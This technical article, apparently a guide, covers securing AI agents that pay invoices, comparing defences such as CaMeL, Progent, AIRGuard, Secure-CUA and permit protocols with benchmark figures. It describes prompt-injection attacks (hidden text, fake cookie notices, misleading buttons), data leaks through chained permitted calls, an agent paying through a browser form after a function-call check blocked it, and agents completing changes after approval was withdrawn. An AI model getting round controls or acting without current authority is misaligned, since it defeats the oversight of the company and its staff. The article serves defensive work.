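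The table gives 2026 results for all three systems. Ma and Schmid ran the AgentDojo tests, and Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard with Claude Sonnet 4.6. AgentTrap uses tampered skills and helper files. DTAP-150 has 150 tasks with MCP tools in fields such as finance and law.

| System | Benchmark | Attack cases that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 0% | 29.9% |
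| Progent | AgentDojo | 3.82% | 60.8% |
| AIRGuard | AgentTrap | 5.5%, down from 36.3% | 84.0%, down from 88.0% |
| AIRGuard | DTAP-150 | 1.0%, down from 7.0% | 72.0%, down from 90.0% |

The benchmarks differ, so the table can't show whether AIRGuard is better than Progent. It does show that the same system can reduce task completion much more on some kinds of work than on others. AIRGuard lowered task completion by four percentage points on AgentTrap and by 18 on DTAP-150, where a language model acting as judge found it clearly overcautious in 18% of ordinary tasks. Progent's effect varies even more. On AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini, an agent using Progent completed 6.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for an unprotected agent.

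If 18% of the invoice agent's payments were mistakenly blocked, a clerk would have to handle three or four invoices a day. The real rate should be much lower, because the company knows exactly which payments to allow, whereas the systems in these tests had to work out the limits of tasks they had never seen.

These controls also depend on tools whose arguments have a clear meaning. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that act entirely through a command line. Neither produced a measurable gain in security, and Progent sharply reduced the number of tasks completed. A company that gives its agent a command-line tool can't expect the protection measured on AgentDojo.

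### Tools that change after review

A register describes a tool as it was on the day of the review. OpenAI warns that an update may add a way to write to a connector that could previously only read. The invoice agent's supplier lookup, for example, might gain an option to correct out-of-date bank details. The company can guard against this by storing a copy of each tool's definition, comparing it with the current one, and blocking new options until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

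That comparison doesn't detect changes to a tool's code if the definition stays the same. The provider of an online tool can rewrite the code without changing the tool's name or arguments. A limit in the accounting system and a credential that can't edit suppliers' records still help in that case.

An agent can also gain new powers by using a tool as intended. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* considers tools that create accounts or credentials. Suppose a company lets its agent register on a supplier's website to download invoices, and the new account can also order goods. The agent can now make purchases, even though the registration tool hasn't changed. The paper proposes a second authorisation step after the website creates the account and before the agent can use it.

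### Permitted tools that do harm together

If a policy checks each call separately, an agent can leak data through a series of permitted calls, such as reading a confidential price list and then writing to a supplier. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name how to limit combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

One remedy is to keep a history of the agent's actions. AIRGuard does this and applies stricter checks when it detects a dangerous sequence, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network. Zhu and Wang's system labels the result of a confidential read. If the agent later sends that result to an outsider, the system treats the two steps together as a disclosure. Both methods depend on detecting the sequence. Qin and colleagues examined 17 attacks that had succeeded despite AIRGuard and found that in 11 of them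 it had failed to identify the decisive action as dangerous.

Another remedy is to keep private data from the agent. In Ma and Schmid's system, the agent receives a label such as "INV_42" and a short summary instead of the invoice itself. It can pass the label to other tools, but only a trusted program can exchange it for the document. On AgentLeak, a benchmark that looks for private data in agents' answers and in what they pass to each other, this reduced the share of cases with a leak from 93.95% to 3.23%. Another defence, Faramesh, stopped every attack on ASB but left the AgentLeak figure at 93.95%, which shows that blocking bad actions doesn't necessarily protect data.

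The summary can still leak, so it should contain no more than the agent needs. The invoice agent has no email account, but if it were fooled, it could still send out one supplier's prices by putting them in the reference field of a payment to another. The company can prevent this by accepting only references that match a fixed format.

### Valid arguments, wrong payment

Ma and colleagues propose ROPE, a system designed to avoid the drawbacks of CaMeL and Progent. It accepts values from sources the user has named, if the computer system can verify those sources. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, ROPE completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks and let 0.3% of attacks succeed.

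In one test, a user asks an agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. The bill is genuine, but ROPE blocks the payment because an attacker who could write in the bill could have put a different account number in the same place. No rule about where a value came from can distinguish the genuine number from a fraudulent one. The invoice company avoids this problem by taking account numbers from its supplier records, so a fraudster would have to corrupt those records, perhaps by persuading an employee to update them.

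Across all the tests with fixed attacks, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel the attacker wanted to promote, and the agent made no tool call. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a malicious link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive choice entirely to a document the attacker could edit.

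Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Progent, which can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. For instance, an attacker could persuade an agent choosing among approved suppliers to favour the attacker's product. The invoice agent has less choice, but a manager could approve an invoice for paper that never arrived. The supplier, amount and account would match the company's records, and the payment would pass all five checks. To catch this, someone would have to compare the invoice with the delivery record before approving it.

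## What controls does a computer-using agent need?

When the invoice agent works through a graphical interface, its request to pay Hartley Paper ends in a click at screen coordinates (1012, 688). The policy rule that checked the function call can't check this request, because a click doesn't include the supplier, amount or account.

The company therefore has to apply its controls at points other than the click itself. It can restrict the agent's environment, inspect what the agent reads, work out what each action will do before the harness performs it, and set limits in the accounting system.

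### A separate place to work

Anthropic advises developers to run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container also keeps programs apart, but it shares the core of the host's operating system, so it uses fewer resources and, as Huang and colleagues note, is generally less isolated. In either one, the agent cannot access the clerk's files and open programs unless somebody puts them there.

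OpenAI warns against connecting personal files, credentials or the Docker socket to the agent's container, which developers sometimes do for convenience. Programs control the container software through the Docker socket, so a program with access to it can often take over the host machine.

The agent's browser also needs to be separate from the user's. According to its documentation, OpenClaw, a personal agent, lets users choose between giving it its own browser profile, with its own cookies and saved logins, and attaching it to their real Chrome session, where it can use every account that is signed in.

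The agent also needs its own account on the machine. Copilot Studio, a Microsoft service for building agents, runs an agent with its maker's credentials by default. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* warns that anyone who uses a shared agent with this setting can act with its maker's access on that machine. If the finance director built the invoice agent and shared it with an intern, the intern would have the director's access.

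The company should therefore give the invoice agent its own machine account, a fresh browser profile and a virtual machine with little on it except a browser. In the accounting system, the agent should use the restricted account described earlier.

### Lists of sites and programs

By default, a Copilot Studio agent can operate any website or program on its machine. A company can supply a list of permitted ones, but Microsoft explains that the list only stops the agent from acting elsewhere. For example, if the list contains microsoft.com and the Edge browser, the agent can still open Bing from Edge's search bar, but it can't click or type there.

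That gap matters because opening a page may be enough to cause harm. The agent may read an attacker's instructions on the page, and a search engine receives whatever the agent types into it. Microsoft also recommends restricting the browser to trusted sites, and OpenAI recommends network rules that allow only the sites a task requires. Network rules are harder to bypass than browser restrictions because they apply to every program on the machine.

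Lists of approved programs have a similar weakness, because an approved program can open one that isn't on the list. In Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works on the user's desktop, the user approves each application separately. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the example of a link in an email program that opens in Chrome, which the user hasn't approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

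Approving some programs also gives the agent much more access than the program's name suggests. For example, a user who approves a terminal window lets the agent run commands. Anthropic's coding product flags programs that give access to a command line, files or system settings before the user approves them.

The invoice agent needs only the accounting system and a connection to the model, so its network rules can be very tight. It would be unable to open a link to another site in a supplier's document. But when a company adds a website to Microsoft's list, the list includes every page on that site. The pages for paying invoices and editing bank details are on the same site, so only the agent's account permissions can give it access to one and not the other.

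### Logging in without showing the password

The simplest way to let an agent log in is to put the username and password in its prompt. Anthropic tells developers how to do this, but warns that logging in increases the risk of a bad outcome from prompt injection. Its list of precautions, however, advises against giving the model login details, to prevent theft.

Copilot Studio can keep passwords out of the prompt. A company stores each password in advance with the website or program it belongs to, and Copilot Studio enters it when a sign-in page appears. Microsoft says it encrypts the password and never exposes it to the model. Because each password is tied to a specific address, a fake login page at a different address shouldn't receive it.

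This works on all websites and most ordinary Windows programs. It may not work on programs written in Java or reached through remote-desktop software such as Citrix, which some companies use to run their older accounting packages.

Hiding the password protects only the password. Once the agent has logged in, it can use the account without knowing how it got there.

### What current products do

The main suppliers leave different parts of this work to the customer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all supply computer use to developers as a component. Anthropic also offers it to individual users through Cowork and a browser extension. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes the extension. Microsoft's entry below is for the preview version of its service.

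| Product | Where the agent works | Checks supplied with the product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tool for developers | An environment the developer builds | Programs scan screenshots for injected instructions |
| Anthropic's Cowork | The user's own desktop, with no sandbox | Approval for each application, a blocklist and scans for injection |
| Anthropic's Claude in Chrome | The user's browser | A choice of approval modes, site lists for organisations and a list of prohibited actions |
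| OpenAI's tool for developers | An isolated browser or virtual machine, which the developer should provide | Safety checks that can hold up an action |
| Google's tool for developers | An environment that the developer's application controls | A label on an action: allowed, needs confirmation or blocked |
| Microsoft's Copilot Studio | A Windows computer the company sets up | An optional list of sites and programs, and an email to a reviewer about suspected harmful instructions |

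Most of these checks depend on the developer to enforce them. OpenAI expects the developer's sandbox to enforce time limits and permission rules. With Google's tool, the application receives the label and then carries out the action itself. Google may also send no label when an action is allowed, so a developer can't tell from a missing label alone whether the check ran.

Two of Anthropic's products are unsuitable for the invoice job. Claude in Chrome prohibits purchases and financial transactions whatever permissions the user has given, and Anthropic strongly advises against using Cowork to manage financial accounts. The company would have to build its agent with one of the tools for developers or with Copilot Studio.

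Microsoft's sample instructions tell an agent to open an invoice PDF, copy the data into a form and submit it, with "no confirmation needed". The sample uses a demonstration website and doesn't pay anyone. But if a company copied the wording for real payments, the agent would submit payment details from a supplier's document without anyone checking them.

OpenAI separates permission from approval. According to its *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, a policy that allows an operation doesn't approve it on an employee's behalf. An ordinary approval for a website can expire after one message or one conversation, so a clerk's approval for this morning's invoices may not cover tomorrow's.

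### Inspecting what the agent reads

Even on a tightly restricted machine, the agent may read text that an attacker wrote. Anthropic gives the example of an email with instructions in white text on a white background, which the user can't see but the agent can read. Anthropic's classifiers look for hidden text, altered images and deceptive interface elements, such as fake buttons.

In Anthropic's developer tools, the classifiers scan output from the screen or browser, including screenshots. If they find a likely prompt injection, they tell the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. The classifiers only warn the model, which then decides what to do. Anthropic lets customers turn the scans off because they don't suit some uses, such as agents that work with no person available.

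These scans made little difference in Anthropic's Shade tests of screen use, as described earlier. The invoice job may also be hard for them, because genuine suppliers do send notes saying "we have changed banks, please use the account below". A classifier might miss the fraud, or annoy the staff by flagging every such note.

There is less evidence about other suppliers. Google says it trained Gemini 3.5 Flash against prompt injection, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted in June 2026 that Google hadn't backed this with published research or attack tests.

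It is safer to keep suppliers' documents away from the agent altogether. If the agent works through a screen, the company can do this by giving it an accounting login that can't open attachments.

### Working out what a click will do

Before the harness performs a click, a checking program can try to predict what the click will do. The program needs information about the control being clicked, the page it is on, the contents of the form and the user's request. The control's label alone isn't enough, as these illustrative cases show.

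| Action | Context | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Save" | A note on the agent's own to-do list | Allow |
| Click "Save" | The page with a supplier's bank details | Block |
| Click "Pay" | Invoice 2041, approved and unpaid, £1,840 | Allow |
| Click "Pay" | An approved invoice for £6,500 | Ask a manager |
| Press Enter | A completed payment form is active | Treat as a click on "Pay" |

Anthropic's *Browser use tool* makes some of this easier. The harness gives the model a list of the page's elements, each with a label and a reference. The model can then request a click on a reference instead of a point, so the harness can identify exactly which element the click targets. For content that the page's structure doesn't describe, such as a remote desktop shown inside a browser window, the model still has to use coordinates.

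The same tool can run scripts in a web page, but this option is off by default. The company should leave it off, because a script could submit the payment form without clicking anything, and a program that checks only clicks would miss the submission.

Models also send several actions at once. One response might select the amount box, type a figure and click "Pay". If developers want a person to confirm consequential actions, Anthropic tells them to check before each action in the group, because a single check at the start could let the payment through.

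Google's Gemini 3 models attach a reason to each action they propose. This may help a reviewer, but a model that has treated a fake invoice as real will give a reason based on that invoice.

### Rules for each control on the screen

Gong and colleagues built CSAgent, a fuller version of this check. It analyses the application's code to link on-screen controls to the functions they trigger. When an agent proposes a click, CSAgent finds the control at those coordinates, looks up its function and applies the rules for that function.

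Each function is in one of three classes. Normal functions are always allowed, dangerous ones need special handling, such as the user's confirmation, and conditional ones are allowed under rules that depend on the user's purpose. For example, an agent clearing out temporary files may delete a file only if it is old and in a temporary folder. If the user asked to delete a particular file, the agent may delete only the file named in the request. A language model writes these rules during the application's development, and people can correct them before any agent runs.

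Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on Android apps by pairing users' requests with actions that contradicted them. CSAgent wrongly allowed 1.21% of these actions. This is a good test of the rules, but an attacker who can disguise a harmful action as a permitted one would be harder to stop.

On the Android tasks, CSAgent increased task time by less than 5% and reduced the agent's performance by less than 5%. Both effects were larger on AgentDojo, where agents call functions and face real injections. Tasks took 48% longer, and the share of the user's tasks completed under attack fell from 53.75% to 35.48%. Gong and colleagues had classed email and web pages as untrusted, so CSAgent often stopped to ask for confirmation. They ended the task whenever a rule failed, so some of those tasks would have been completed if a user had answered the question.

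### Planning before seeing the screen

CaMeL, described in the last section, protects a function-calling agent by having one model write the whole plan before any model reads untrusted content. This is much harder for a computer-using agent because the plan depends on what is on the screen, such as whether the browser is open, whether a notice covers the page and where the "Pay" button is. Giving the planning model a screenshot would provide this information but could also expose the model to an attacker's text.

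Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL by making the planner prepare for many possible screens. A much simplified plan for the invoice agent might look like this:

```
IF the screen shows a notice covering the page
    find its close button and click it
find invoice 2041 and click it
IF the screen shows invoice 2041 from Hartley Paper
    find the "Pay" button and click it
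OTHERWISE stop
```

Other models look at the screen, find the buttons and answer the questions after "IF". As in the original CaMeL, these models can't add steps to the plan.

Real plans are far longer. They averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo, and 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches for computer use. Roughly half of each computer-use plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

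Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 automatically scored tasks in OSWorld. With protection, it completed 62 of them, or 57%, in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first attempt. The 28% figure is more relevant for an agent that pays invoices, because it can't try five plans and keep the best result, as an agent that edits a document can.

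The protection was fairly cheap. It used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and suppliers charge for. The planner's quality mattered most, so newer models may do considerably better.

An attacker can still influence which branch of its plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many plans for web tasks include a step that closes cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and using a second model as a check, and found attacks that got past both.

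The riskiest step in the invoice plan is "find the 'Pay' button". Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) attacked a similar step in *Secure-CUA*. They asked the CaMeL agent to upvote a forum post and placed misleading content on the page. In four of five runs, the agent followed its plan but downvoted a different post, because the model that located the button returned the wrong coordinates.

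### Planning one step at a time

Secure-CUA, the system that Choudhary and colleagues propose instead, makes a new plan after every step, so the planner doesn't have to anticipate the whole task. For each step:

1. The harness covers the untrusted parts of the screen with labelled placeholders.
2. A model that sees only the covered screen writes a short program for the next action. The program sets out which questions it will ask about the covered parts and how it may use the answers.
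3. A separate model reads the covered parts and answers those questions.
4. Another model finds the right button or box on the covered screen, and the harness performs the action.

In the paper's example, a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's "Description" field. The review contains an instruction to paste it into the "Title" field instead. The program has already set "Description" as the destination, so the agent pastes the whole review there, including the instruction.

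The invoice agent could copy payment references from suppliers' documents in the same way. As with CaMeL, a reference might be wrong, but it couldn't change the payee.

Choudhary and colleagues ran Secure-CUA on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites, including a shop and its administration pages. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks on average, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the CaMeL agent. The comparison with CaMeL is somewhat unfair because the CaMeL agent always used GPT-5 as its planner, while Secure-CUA used newer models.

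Secure-CUA's effect also varied widely around the averages. It raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate by 20.4 percentage points on the shop's administration pages, but lowered Claude Opus 5's by 13.4 points in one of the tests. A company would have to test Secure-CUA with its own model and software.

Secure-CUA took an average of 426 seconds a task, about three times as long as the unprotected agent. At that speed, the invoice agent would need almost two and a half hours to process a day's 20 invoices, which would hardly matter if it worked overnight.

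The more serious gap is that the 400 tasks included no attacks. Choudhary and colleagues instead prove that untrusted content can influence the agent only in ways the program permits, provided the system labels all such content correctly. They wrote the labelling rules by hand, and only for websites. Labelling mistakes would be easy to make in an accounting system, because a supplier may have written an invoice description that appears on the company's own page in the same typeface as everything else.

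### What can still go wrong in a logged-in session

The invoice agent has to log in to the accounting system to pay anyone. After that, the system treats whatever the agent's browser submits as coming from an authorised user, and several risks remain even if the company has set up everything else well.

The agent may also misjudge whether an action worked. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after each step. The opposite mistake could cost more, because an agent that treats a successful payment as failed may pay the invoice twice.

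The agent can also read anything its account can open. A hidden instruction on one permitted page could send the agent to other permitted pages. A list of permitted sites wouldn't prevent this, because the agent never leaves the accounting system.

When a task requires a logged-in session, Anthropic recommends using a dedicated account with few privileges and having a person confirm any changes to the account. The restricted account gives more protection because its limits still apply when nobody is watching.

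### Why the accounting system needs its own limits

Suppose, as an illustration, that every on-screen control fails at once. The agent reads a fraudster's note, the classifier misses it, and the checking program misclassifies the click on "Pay" as harmless. The agent submits a payment of £1,840 for invoice 2041, but to the wrong account, ending in 3316.

The accounting system still receives the completed form, so it can compare the account with the one on record for Hartley Paper, which ends in 7702, and reject the payment if they differ. This check doesn't depend on what was on the screen or why the agent chose that account. The payment caps and the duplicate check described earlier still work for the same reason.

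Like the supplier list, these limits work only if the agent can't change them. An agent using an administrator's login might be able to raise its own cap. The company also has to make sure the limits apply to payments made through the screen, not just those made through the programming interface.

In Zhu and Wang's design, an on-screen approval doesn't complete an action, and the agent's report of success doesn't count as proof. The company should therefore check the accounting system's records, not the agent's final message, to see what it has paid.

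Some accounting packages can't enforce such limits, and the one from 2005 may be among them. If so, the company could set the limits at its bank instead. It could pay suppliers from a separate account that staff top up with £20,000 each morning, and ask the bank to allow payments only to listed suppliers. Even an agent that got past every check in the office couldn't spend more than the account held.

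## What if one agent can act through both?

So far, the invoice agent has paid either by function call or through the screen. A mixed agent can do both. The company might give it the three accounting tools for ordinary payments and a signed-in browser for anything the tools can't do.

Suppose the harness blocks any call to `submit_payment` above £2,000, but nothing checks the payment form in the browser. (All figures in the invoice example are illustrative.) The agent calls the function to pay £6,500, the harness blocks the call, and the agent pays through the form instead. The check on the function call worked as designed but did not prevent the payment. No attacker is involved, because the agent is only trying to finish its task.

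Zhu and Cai warn that if the two surfaces don't share a policy, the fallback becomes a way around the controls. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) argue more strictly that if an agent can cause a type of effect through even one path that avoids the checkpoint, the system guarantees nothing about that type of effect. The company therefore has to control the effect and not just the tool. For example, removing the email tool doesn't prevent an agent from sending out a confidential price list through a web form or the command line.

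### A permit for one route

Zhu and Wang designed their October protocol for agents with several ways to act. It has five steps:

1. **List every route.** The company starts from a lasting effect, such as money leaving its account, and works backwards to every screen, command, function, script and MCP tool that can cause it. It then draws a map of these routes and checks that all of them pass through a checkpoint. If the checkpoint is deleted from the map, no route should still reach the effect.
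2. **Translate each request into a common description.** A click on "Pay" and a function call both become a record with the same ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the recipient and the quantity. The record also states any value that the route would fill in by default.
3. **Issue a permit for one route.** If the rules allow the action, the agent gets a single-use permit for that exact action by that route. The permit also records the current state of the relevant data.
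4. **Check again at the moment of execution.** The checkpoint translates the request afresh, compares it with the permit, and rereads the data and the rules.
5. **Accept success only on a receipt.** The affected system must return a receipt that matches the permit.

Suppose the agent opens invoice 2041 on the screen and fills in the form. The checkpoint identifies the pending click as a payment of £1,840 to Hartley Paper's account ending in 7702. The rules allow it, so the agent gets a permit for the screen. Then the page freezes, and the agent calls `submit_payment` with the same permit.

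The checkpoint refuses the call and cancels the permit, so no money moves. The agent has to request a new permit for the function call. The rules produce the same result because the description of the payment hasn't changed, so the manager doesn't have to approve the invoice again. The accounting system pays and returns a receipt.

The first call is refused, even though the company had authorised the payment, because the two routes may behave differently. For example, the form might pay on the due date, while the function pays at once by default. Step 2 should reveal that difference, and limiting the permit to one route is a second defence in case it doesn't.

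Switching routes is most dangerous when a payment has gone through but the confirmation is lost. The agent sees an error and pays again through the screen. Under the protocol, both permits carry the same identifier for the task and request, so the accounting system refuses the second payment. Without a receipt, the first payment is treated as unresolved until someone looks it up.

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) use a similar rule in *AID-Guard*, where a lost response never justifies a blind retry. They checked how it would work with Stripe, a payment service, and all 210 trials ended as they had predicted.

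### If the bank details change before payment

Suppose the agent keeps working through the screen. It gets its permit at 10:00, when Hartley Paper's record lists the account ending in 7702. At 10:02, a fraudster persuades an employee to change the account to one ending in 3316. At 10:03, the agent clicks "Pay". The checkpoint rereads the record, detects that it has changed since 10:00 and blocks the payment.

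The agent can then request a new permit, and this time the company's ordinary rule may let the fraud through. That rule compares the account in the request with the one on the supplier's record, and both now end in 3316. The protocol detects changes but not whether they are honest, so the company needs another rule, such as holding any payment to a recently changed account until someone confirms the change with the supplier.

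Rereading the record matters even more if `submit_payment` takes only an invoice number and looks up the account itself. After 10:02, the function would find the fraudster's account and pay it, even though nothing in the request was wrong.

The company also has to decide which data the permit depends on. If the permit records only the state of the invoice, the checkpoint won't detect a change to the supplier's record. If it covers too much, a new phone number for Hartley Paper will block the payment. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested two kinds of check on nine harmless changes. Checks tied to the relevant facts allowed all nine actions, while checks tied to a counter for the whole service blocked all nine.

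### Approvals that no longer apply

Approvals also go out of date in other ways, such as when a manager withdraws one. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security notices about flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval still applied after something changed, such as when someone rewrote a script that a user had approved running. Because 13 of the 17 notices concern OpenClaw, they are evidence that the problem exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

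He also tested whether agents would notice such changes on their own. He gave them 18 office-style tasks and told them to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how often the agent then completed the task without authority.

| Model | Nobody told the agent | The agent received a notice | The agent could look up the status |
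|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's filters refused many of its requests. The first column is partly unfair to the models, because in most of those runs they had no way to discover the change. In 14 of the 36, however, they could have found it with their tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in eight and Sonnet 5.5 in nine.

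The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice that reached them in time. A company can't rely on that, because authority may be withdrawn after the agent's last check. In tests with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, the software carried out 28 changes that were no longer authorised, and the model had no turn in which it could stop them. When Santos-Grueiro added a program that checked current authority just before each tool ran, it blocked all 28.

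The check must also require a single approval to meet every condition, as Santos-Grueiro's system does. Suppose one manager approves invoice 2041 at £1,840. Hartley Paper then corrects the invoice to £1,940, and a second manager approves the correction but withdraws that approval an hour later. A program that checked separately for a live approval and for any approval of the current version would find both, although no live approval covers £1,940. Santos-Grueiro built cases like this for his tests but didn't find any among the 17 notices.

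### How well has anyone tested the protocol?

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol on 12 kinds of effect, including deleting a document, granting access and recording a ledger entry. An agent could cause each effect through any of five interfaces, making 60 routes in all: a screen, a command line, an API, a script and MCP. They ran 1,732 scenarios through each of two versions of the software, which produced 3,464 traces, or records of a run. The protocol gave the intended result every time, allowing 960 actions, refusing 2,312 and allowing 192 only after the agent had obtained a new permit.

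They also worked out how many scenarios a weaker set of checks would have handled correctly.

| Checks in force | Scenarios handled correctly, out of 1,732 |
|---|---|
| A guard on the screen only | 576 |
| A check of current data only | 672 |
| One shared policy for all interfaces | 1,440 |
| The full protocol | 1,732 |

A shared policy therefore provides most of the protection. It failed in 292 scenarios: 96 in which data changed before execution, 100 in which permitted actions added up to a forbidden disclosure, and 96 in which the agent switched routes. In the route-switching scenarios, the action itself was authorised and the mistake was accepting an old permit, so they are weak evidence that single-route permits prevent much harm.

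The percentages would change with a different mix of scenarios, so they don't estimate how often a real agent would get past each set of checks. Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the correct answers. No language model took part, and every request, including those from the screen, arrived as a tidy record. A company would still have to work out what a click at a pair of coordinates means, which is the hard part of checking a computer-using agent. The software and traces are private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

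The guarantee also covers only the routes on the company's list. The software caught all 24 faults that Zhu and Wang introduced into the list and map, such as a missing route or a path around the checkpoint, but it can't catch a route that nobody knew about. Zhu and Wang advise restricting command lines and scripts to defined operations or leaving them out of the protected set, so the guarantee can't cover an agent with an unrestricted command line.

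### When one control hands over to another

CONTINUITY deals with information that is lost or altered between one control and the next. In Zheng and Yang's example, a policy check approves a payment to a merchant's nickname, and a second program replaces the nickname with a bank account. An attacker who has taken over the second program can make it substitute the attacker's account and sign the result. The signature is valid, but it proves only which program produced the request. CONTINUITY therefore requires a trusted directory to confirm that the nickname and the account belong together. If the directory lists the wrong account, the system enforces that incorrect match.

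None of 2,560 simulated attacks caused a harmful effect under CONTINUITY, while the best incomplete combination of controls let 65.6% through. This test, too, ran software without a model, against faults the software's designers had chosen. Zheng and Yang founded a security company, but others can examine their published code.

Santos-Grueiro did so, and the code refused a permit after someone had withdrawn the underlying approval, but accepted one issued for version 7 of a record that had since reached version 8. In the invoice example, the permit would specify the account ending in 7702, so the money would still go there after the supplier's record changed. That would stop the fraud, but it would be a nuisance if Hartley Paper really had closed the old account.

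Other groups are working on the same check. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several recent designs that confirm an agent's authority at the moment its action takes effect.

### Is a limit in the accounting system enough?

Both of the invoice agent's routes end at the accounting system, so a limit there can cover both without translating clicks or issuing permits. Santos-Grueiro's tests support this simpler remedy. A system that made all the checks itself, in the same operation as the change, blocked all 12 unauthorised actions and allowed all 12 authorised ones. Putting his separate checking program in front of that system made it no safer. Checking the data shortly before the change, rather than in the same operation, let nine of the 12 unauthorised actions through.

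The invoice company's accounting system would have to enforce the caps and the duplicate check described earlier, and also confirm that the invoice is still approved and that the supplier's account hasn't changed since approval.

This remedy falls short when the accounting system lacks information it needs. If managers approve invoices in a separate program, the accounting system may have no record that a manager has withdrawn an approval. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval program issue a single-use permission that expires quickly. A withdrawal may then not take effect until the permission expires, so a permission that lasts ten seconds is safer than one that lasts an hour. If the agent's browser can also open the company's online bank, the agent can pay without using the accounting system, so the bank has to enforce the limit on payments.

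### What a company can adopt now

Any company can make the list in step 1, at least for its few most consequential actions. The list should include routes that people forget, such as uploading a file of payments or scheduling one for later. Zhu and Wang recommend repeating the exercise whenever a screen, command or tool changes, including through updates to purchased software.

The simplest fix is to leave the agent only one route to each consequential action. If the invoice agent pays by function call, its browser can use an account that reads records but can't pay. The company loses the browser as a fallback, so a clerk has to make the payments when the programming interface is down, but this is little extra work at 20 invoices a day. If the company keeps both routes, it can try the same forbidden payment through each in a test copy of the accounting system.

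Whether the company can guard against changed data depends on its software. HTTP, the web's standard protocol, lets a program request a change that takes effect only if the record is still at a given version. The company can ask its supplier whether the accounting system supports such requests. A version check doesn't detect a withdrawn approval. The company can also give each payment one identifier, use it on every attempt, and forbid the agent to switch routes until someone has found out whether the first attempt worked.

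Permits for a single route are further from being ready to deploy. CONTINUITY's public code is a prototype that keeps its records in memory, and a company would have to adapt it to its own payment provider. Exact permits can also interfere with ordinary work. The strictest version of Tong and colleagues' system, which allows only actions that the user approved in full detail beforehand, cut the share of legitimate tasks completed by 35 to 44 percentage points. Paying approved invoices is much more predictable than those tasks, but an agent with only one way to pay has little need for such permits.

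## Who or what should approve an action?

The invoice company makes a manager approve payments above £2,000 and lets the agent make smaller ones by itself. It could instead have a person approve every request, have a program approve requests on a person's behalf, or check payments only after the agent has made them.

The table compares these arrangements on an ordinary day. It assumes 20 payments with three requests each, two payments above £2,000, and two minutes for a careful check. (All figures in the invoice example are illustrative.)

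| Arrangement | What the approver sees | Staff time a day | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every request | One request at a time, including harmless lookups | Two hours, and the agent waits 60 times | The clerk stops reading and clicks "Approve" |
| A person approves only consequential actions | The two large payments, with room for details | Four minutes, but the payments wait until the manager is free | The company left a dangerous action off its list, or the manager trusts an agent that is usually right |
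| A program approves | The request, and whatever else its designers let it read | None, except for blocked requests | It misjudges what the user allowed, or blocks a good payment |
| A person reviews afterwards | The finished payments and the log | 40 minutes, with no waiting | The money has already gone, and a plausible mistake may pass |

A company can set different approval requirements for different actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk navigation, while high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval.

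### What should a request for approval contain?

An approver needs to know what the action will do, what it will affect and where the money or data will go. For a large payment, the request might look like this:

```
Effect:       pay £6,500.00 today
Resource:     company current account; invoice 2058, approved 3 December
Destination:  Hartley Paper, account ending 7702 (unchanged since March)
```

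With a function call, the harness can copy the amount, supplier and account from the arguments and look up other details in the company's records. A click gives it only coordinates, so it must first identify the button and read the completed form.

Commands are readable but can be just as uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. One prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, which doesn't show what the script does.

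Even a clear description of an action may leave out the fact that matters because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, the words "unchanged since March" appear nowhere in the payment call, but a manager who read "changed yesterday" instead would probably phone the supplier.

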